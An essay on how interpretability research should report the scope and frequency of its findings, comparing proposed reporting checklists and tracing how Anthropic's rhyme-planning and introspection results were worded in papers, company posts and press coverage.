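In March 2025, Anthropic reported that its researchers had found planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined, though no rule required it to do so. Since then, researchers have made at least three proposals for how interpretability papers should state their claims, and psychologists have an older one for experiments on people. The proposals cover the strength of the evidence, the assumptions behind it, and the models or people to which a result applies, but none requires authors to state how often a mechanism occurs.

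### What authors would have to write

Joshi and colleagues, whose audit compared the wording of claims with the evidence for them, end their paper with a seven-item checklist. Authors first name what they measured, such as a classifier's accuracy at one layer of the model. They mark the kind of evidence their method provides (association, intervention or counterfactual) and the kind their claim needs. If the claim needs more than the method provides, they have to add experiments or choose a weaker verb. They then list the alternatives they haven't ruled out and the conditions they varied, and complete a line that begins "This applies to". The sample answer limits the result to English subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and excludes other languages, larger models and different tasks.

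Lindsey and colleagues could have completed this checklist for the Dallas question in a few lines. They would have written that their evidence came from interventions, that they had not ruled out the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, that they varied the place names, and that the result applies to Claude 3.5 Haiku on questions of this form. Anyone who read this would hesitate to write that "AI" reasons in steps. But the checklist doesn't cover how often the model took the two-step route, so the answers would be the same whether it did so on 2% of such questions or 98%.

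Lin and Liu (2026) make a more demanding proposal in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They borrow a custom from economics, where researchers state the assumptions their causal claims depend on. Authors would say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, which strategy supports it. In the main text, they would number their assumptions and give reasons to believe each one. For every core assumption, they would add a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a description of the finding that would count against it. They would also discuss how their conclusions would change if the key assumptions were wrong.

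Lin and Liu apply the proposal to a well-known 2023 study in which Wang and colleagues used activation patching to find a circuit in GPT-2. Wang and colleagues would have had to state as assumptions that the circuit contained every route to the model's answer, that patching did not activate a parallel route, and that their measure captured the behaviour they wanted to explain. A year later, Makelov and colleagues showed that one form of patching can change a model's behaviour in the expected way through a direction that the behaviour may not normally depend on. Lin and Liu argue that a stated assumption would have given reviewers a chance to raise this problem earlier.

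Lin and Liu's evidence that authors omit statements of their assumptions is weaker than it looks. They picked ten papers and found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them, although six contained a partial discussion. They then had two people code 30 papers and again found no such section. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section of the main text would not appear, so a count of zero was almost certain whatever the papers contained. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed any assumptions, scoring 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu accept that their samples can't show how common the problem is. Their argument rests instead on the fact that a causal claim always depends on assumptions, which is true regardless of the audits.

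Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, considers what would justify extending a finding from one model to another. Components in two models may do the same job, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region in the space of the models' weights or activity. Researchers who write that two models share a mechanism should specify which of these five correspondences they mean. For example, the rhyme depends on the line break in both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B. This is a match in function and does not imply any of the other four.

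Trott tested the idea on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data. The test covered four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random starting points for each. The heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in all of the models, but often in different layers. Claims about when these heads appear therefore generalize across the models much better than claims about where they appear. Trott measured only what the heads attended to, not what they contributed to the models' predictions.

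Psychologists have a similar difficulty generalizing from the people they study. In *Constraints on Generality (COG)* (2017), Simons, Shoda and Lindsay point out that few psychology papers identify the population their results should apply to, which leaves readers to assume the broadest one. They propose that every empirical paper include a statement of the people, materials, procedures and historical circumstances for which the authors expect the result to hold, with reasons. A methods section already describes the sample, such as students at one university. In the new statement, authors would say whether they expect the same result from students elsewhere, from all adults, or only from that group. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology has published guidance on writing these statements, with examples.

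Simons and colleagues also show how such a statement can limit how far a rate applies. In an earlier study, Lindsay and others suggested to students that, as young children, they had put slime in a teacher's desk. A substantial share of the students came to "remember" it, especially those given an old class photograph. In their sample statement for this study, Simons and colleagues warn readers not to use the rate to predict how often people falsely remember childhood sexual abuse. They add that the very high rate with the photograph may be specific to that event and that photograph.

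| Proposal | What authors would write | Does it cover frequency? |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Kind of evidence, alternatives not ruled out, models and tasks covered | No |
| Lin and Liu | Assumptions behind a causal claim, and what follows if they fail | No |
| Trott | The respect in which two models share a mechanism | Across models, but not across prompts |
| Simons and colleagues | The population the result should apply to, and why | Only by limiting what a stated rate applies to |

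One more line on the checklist would fill the gap. Authors would state how many prompts they tried, how they chose them, how many the method worked on, and in how many of those they found the mechanism. Researchers normally know these numbers by the time they write the paper.

### The rabbit finding, rewritten

The most useful of these rules for a general reader are the "This applies to" line, the statement of the target population, and the missing count. The table applies them to the finding about rhymes. The abstract of the paper by Lindsey and colleagues is a single sentence without results, so the short summary of the poetry study replaces it here.

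| Text | Wording in March 2025 | Wording under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, summary | "the model plans its outputs ahead of time" | "In about half of the poems we examined, Claude 3.5 Haiku had active features for possible rhymes before it began the line. In the couplet we traced, suppressing one of these rhymes changed the ending." |
| Company post | "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead" | "When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse, it sometimes picks a rhyme before it starts the line. We saw signs of this in about half of the poems we examined, and we may have missed it in others." |
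| Headline | AI "secretly plans ahead" | "Claude showed signs of planning its rhymes in half of poems tested" |

The new sentences are only a line or two longer. The summary is still incomplete because it gives a share without the number of poems, which only the researchers can supply. The headline needs "signs of" because the researchers counted active features, not plans.

A statement of constraints for the paper's discussion might read: "We expect this result to hold for other rhyming couplets written by Claude 3.5 Haiku. We have not tested whether other models plan rhymes in this way. Our count omits any planned word that our method has no feature for."

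Claims worded like this are also less likely to need correcting when new evidence arrives. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses the same tasks as the study by Hanna and Ameisen and also finds that even large models "seldom plan far ahead" when completing couplets. This finding contradicts the claim that AI plans ahead, but not the rewritten headline, which is about one company's model and a particular set of poems.

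### The 20% figure from paper to press

Better wording in a paper would achieve little if the figures never reached the public. Anthropic's research on introspection, published in October 2025, offers a way to check whether they do, because the researchers stated a rate.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether Claude models can detect changes to their own internal activity. To get a pattern for a word, the researchers asked a model to talk about the word, recorded its activity just before it answered, and subtracted the average activity for other words. They then told the model that they might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected anything. An attempt counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the word correctly. With 50 randomly selected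 words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought.

This rate is much better documented than the "half" for the poems, since readers know how the researchers chose the words, what counted as a success and how often the model raised a false alarm. But it is the rate for the layer and injection strength that worked best among those the researchers tried. It is also imprecise. If it represents 10 successes with 50 words, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 11% to 33%.

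The abstract omits the success rate and calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". Soon after the first examples in its post *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), Anthropic writes that the method often doesn't work and that even the best version succeeded only about 20% of the time. It later repeats that models fail most of the time, and answers a question about how useful such an unreliable ability could be. The March 2025 post had no comparable statement about the quarter of prompts on which its method worked.

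VentureBeat gives the figure in the fifth paragraph of its article, with the words "under optimal conditions", and again in a subheading. In the headline, it leaves out the rate and says only that scientists hacked Claude's brain "and it noticed".

Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) gives no figures, although it draws on an interview with Jack Lindsey, who led the research. It mentions a "limited ability" but also says the models answer questions about their internal states "with surprising accuracy", which is hard to reconcile with their failure in four out of five trials under the best conditions. The article does keep a different limit, explaining that the research isn't about Claude "waking up" and that Lindsey avoids the term "self-awareness".

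Other writers expressed the frequency in words. In *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*, an article for IBM, Brodsky writes that the models "occasionally" noticed the changes and that the phenomenon appeared "rarely". Both words fit a rate of 20% or less. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* has no qualifier in its headline but uses "sometimes" in the text. *AI is becoming introspective* also has an unqualified headline, but below it limits the finding to "some experimental conditions". In a newspaper column, *Can AI Clean Its Own House?*, King (2025) calls the announcement modest and careful, but reports that Anthropic had "detected introspection in their models".

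| Text | How often, in its own words |
|---|---|
| Paper, abstract | "highly unreliable and context-dependent" |
| Paper, main text | "about 20% of the time" |
| Anthropic, company post | "about 20% of the time" |
| VentureBeat, article | "only about 20 percent of the time under optimal conditions" |
| Axios | "with surprising accuracy" |
| Brodsky | "occasionally", "rarely" |
| Transformer | "can identify" in the headline, "sometimes" in the text |

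The VentureBeat article covers both the introspection results and the finding about rhymes, which it wrongly attributes to the new research. It gives a success rate for introspection but says the model "engaged in forward planning" without indicating how often. Anthropic's post likewise gave a rate only for introspection. This fits what Sumner and colleagues found about caveats in press releases. But it is only one article, and it may have included the 20% success rate because the figure is striking in itself.

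Press coverage can repeat a figure correctly but leave out the cases it covers. VentureBeat's subheading, "Claude succeeded 20% of the time", could easily be read to mean that Claude is right about itself one time in five. The researchers measured only how often the model detected a concept that they had planted at the most favourable layer and strength. The study did not check a random sample of Claude's ordinary statements about itself against its internal activity. A reporting rule should therefore require the rate and the cases it covers to appear in the same sentence, for example "Claude Opus 4.1 detected about 20% of the concepts that researchers planted in it."

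### Do the rules burden exploratory work?

Researchers looking for unknown mechanisms can't always say in advance what they will count, and rules designed for finished experiments could discourage them. Joshi and colleagues reply that their checklist is not meant to discourage exploration or make publication harder. They think a paper with a narrow claim and clear scope contributes more than one whose wording suggests evidence it doesn't have.

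The requirement adds very little work, at least for existence claims. In one experiment for *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the models had to name an injected word while also copying out a sentence. The result depended on details of the prompt, and the researchers describe it as "an existence proof of the introspective capability, rather than a statement about its generality". They met the requirement with that one sentence and didn't need an extra experiment.

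The objection has more force against Lin and Liu, who want a reason for every assumption and a test or something similar for every core assumption. They concede that such sections could turn into boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers learn to distinguish real tests from perfunctory ones. They also exempt papers that avoid causal language. This spares purely descriptive work, but authors could also avoid the requirements by removing the word "causes" and leaving "the model plans" in place, a change most reporters would not notice.

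Another version of the objection is that interpretability should be judged by its usefulness. Joshi and colleagues attribute this view to Nanda and others, who recommend choosing practical test tasks that stand in for a larger goal and measuring progress by results on them. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the goal, which is again a question of scope. They cite feature-based classifiers that worked on the data used to develop them but failed on other kinds of data.

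Another objection is that a case study describes a single model and makes no general claim, so it needs no rule about generalization. Trott accepts the logic but doubts that it fits the field, since many interpretability researchers hope to find mechanisms common to many models. A related argument is that automated tools will soon make it easy to examine each new model directly. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how the models resemble each other. Automation strengthens the case for a rule on reporting frequency. When a graph costs five cents, as it did for Patel and colleagues, measuring frequency over 100 prompts is no longer much of a burden.

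### No agreed population, and tools that miss cases

Researchers have no standard collection of prompts to sample from, so any rate depends on the prompts they choose. In the introspection study, Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", so a list with more of them would have produced a higher rate. The researchers also varied the question. One version let the model talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, because they worried that it might claim to detect a thought merely to talk about the injected word. The detection rate was 18% in 50 trials, close to the original. But when they asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining that they might inject a thought, just 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection.

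These results are a good reason to report the rate along with a description of the population of prompts it was measured on. Researchers don't have to agree on one collection of prompts as long as each group says which it used. Trott similarly argues that the models available to researchers are not a representative sample of possible models, because companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes, but that whether findings generalize is no less important a question because it is hard to answer.

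Interpretability tools also miss mechanisms, so a rate may reflect the tool's limits as much as the model's behavior. This applies to the count for the poems and, less obviously, to the 20% success rate for introspection. In the introspection study, the researchers knew when they had injected a pattern, so they could count every failure to report it. But they couldn't be certain that the pattern had the same meaning for the model as it did for them. Weak injections went unnoticed, and strong ones could produce confusion. After one injection of "dust", the model described a tiny speck, as if it could see the dust. Problems with the injection may therefore have caused some of the 80% of failures.

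Describing the count accurately answers this objection reasonably well. "We detected planned words in about half of the poems" is true no matter how many plans the tool missed, but "the model planned in half of the poems" may not be. Authors who know that their tool misses cases can add that the figure is probably too low.

### Underclaiming

Too much caution can also mislead readers. Turning the 20% figure into a report that Claude fails to notice its own thoughts 80% of the time would understate what the experiment showed. Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode", because the task had not appeared in the model's training and the model had to detect the injection in a single pass. He also said that people shouldn't dismiss models' statements about themselves out of hand, but shouldn't trust them all, or even most, of the time.

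Rates also go out of date. In the same post that gave the 20% figure, Anthropic predicted that the ability would probably improve, since the most capable models it tested had done best. The company has released several newer models since October 2025. Quoting 20% as a fact about "Claude" may now understate what current models can do, and applying the rabbit finding to every Claude model may overstate that finding. Writers can avoid both errors by giving the model's version and the date.

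A rule that only added "may" and "might" would deserve this criticism. The better rules require claims to match the evidence, which sometimes permits a stronger sentence. For example, a paper can say without a "may" that Haiku's line ended in "habit" when researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, because they observed that result.

### Rules for companies and newsrooms

The proposals are mostly aimed at journals and conferences. Lin and Liu ask NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the main machine-learning conferences, to add their requirements to the existing author checklists. Simons and colleagues want journal editors to require a statement from every author, because careful authors would otherwise compete with others who make bolder claims. They argue that stating a limit also benefits authors, by protecting them from embarrassment if a result turns out to be narrower than readers assumed.

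Anthropic published its papers on planning and introspection on its own website, so a conference checklist would not have covered them. A company would have to adopt the rules voluntarily and apply them to its posts as well. Newsrooms may still ignore a figure, as Axios did, but reporters can't repeat one that the company has left out. Anthropic stated a low success rate prominently in its introspection post and still got coverage.

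But reporting a rate doesn't prevent every kind of exaggeration. After Anthropic announced *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026, Bergmann observed that readers often took its analogy with conscious thought as a claim that Claude is conscious. J-space is the researchers' name for the patterns that Claude can describe and control. Each pattern is linked to a word, and according to Anthropic an active pattern means that the word is on the model's mind, not that the model is about to say it. In the newsletter piece *Mind the J-Space*, saanyaojha contrasted the paper's narrower claim with the "inevitable headlines" that Claude is conscious. Stating how often a pattern is active would not correct that misreading, because the mistake is about what the patterns are.

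For this announcement, the company used a different safeguard. Two neuroscientists exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey in May and June, before publication, and the company hosts their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). They write that Anthropic's report was still changing during that time, partly in response to their questions, and they mark the passages that discuss findings made after their first draft. Outside readers with this kind of access could also ask how many prompts the researchers tried and on how many the method worked, early enough for the answer to go in the post.
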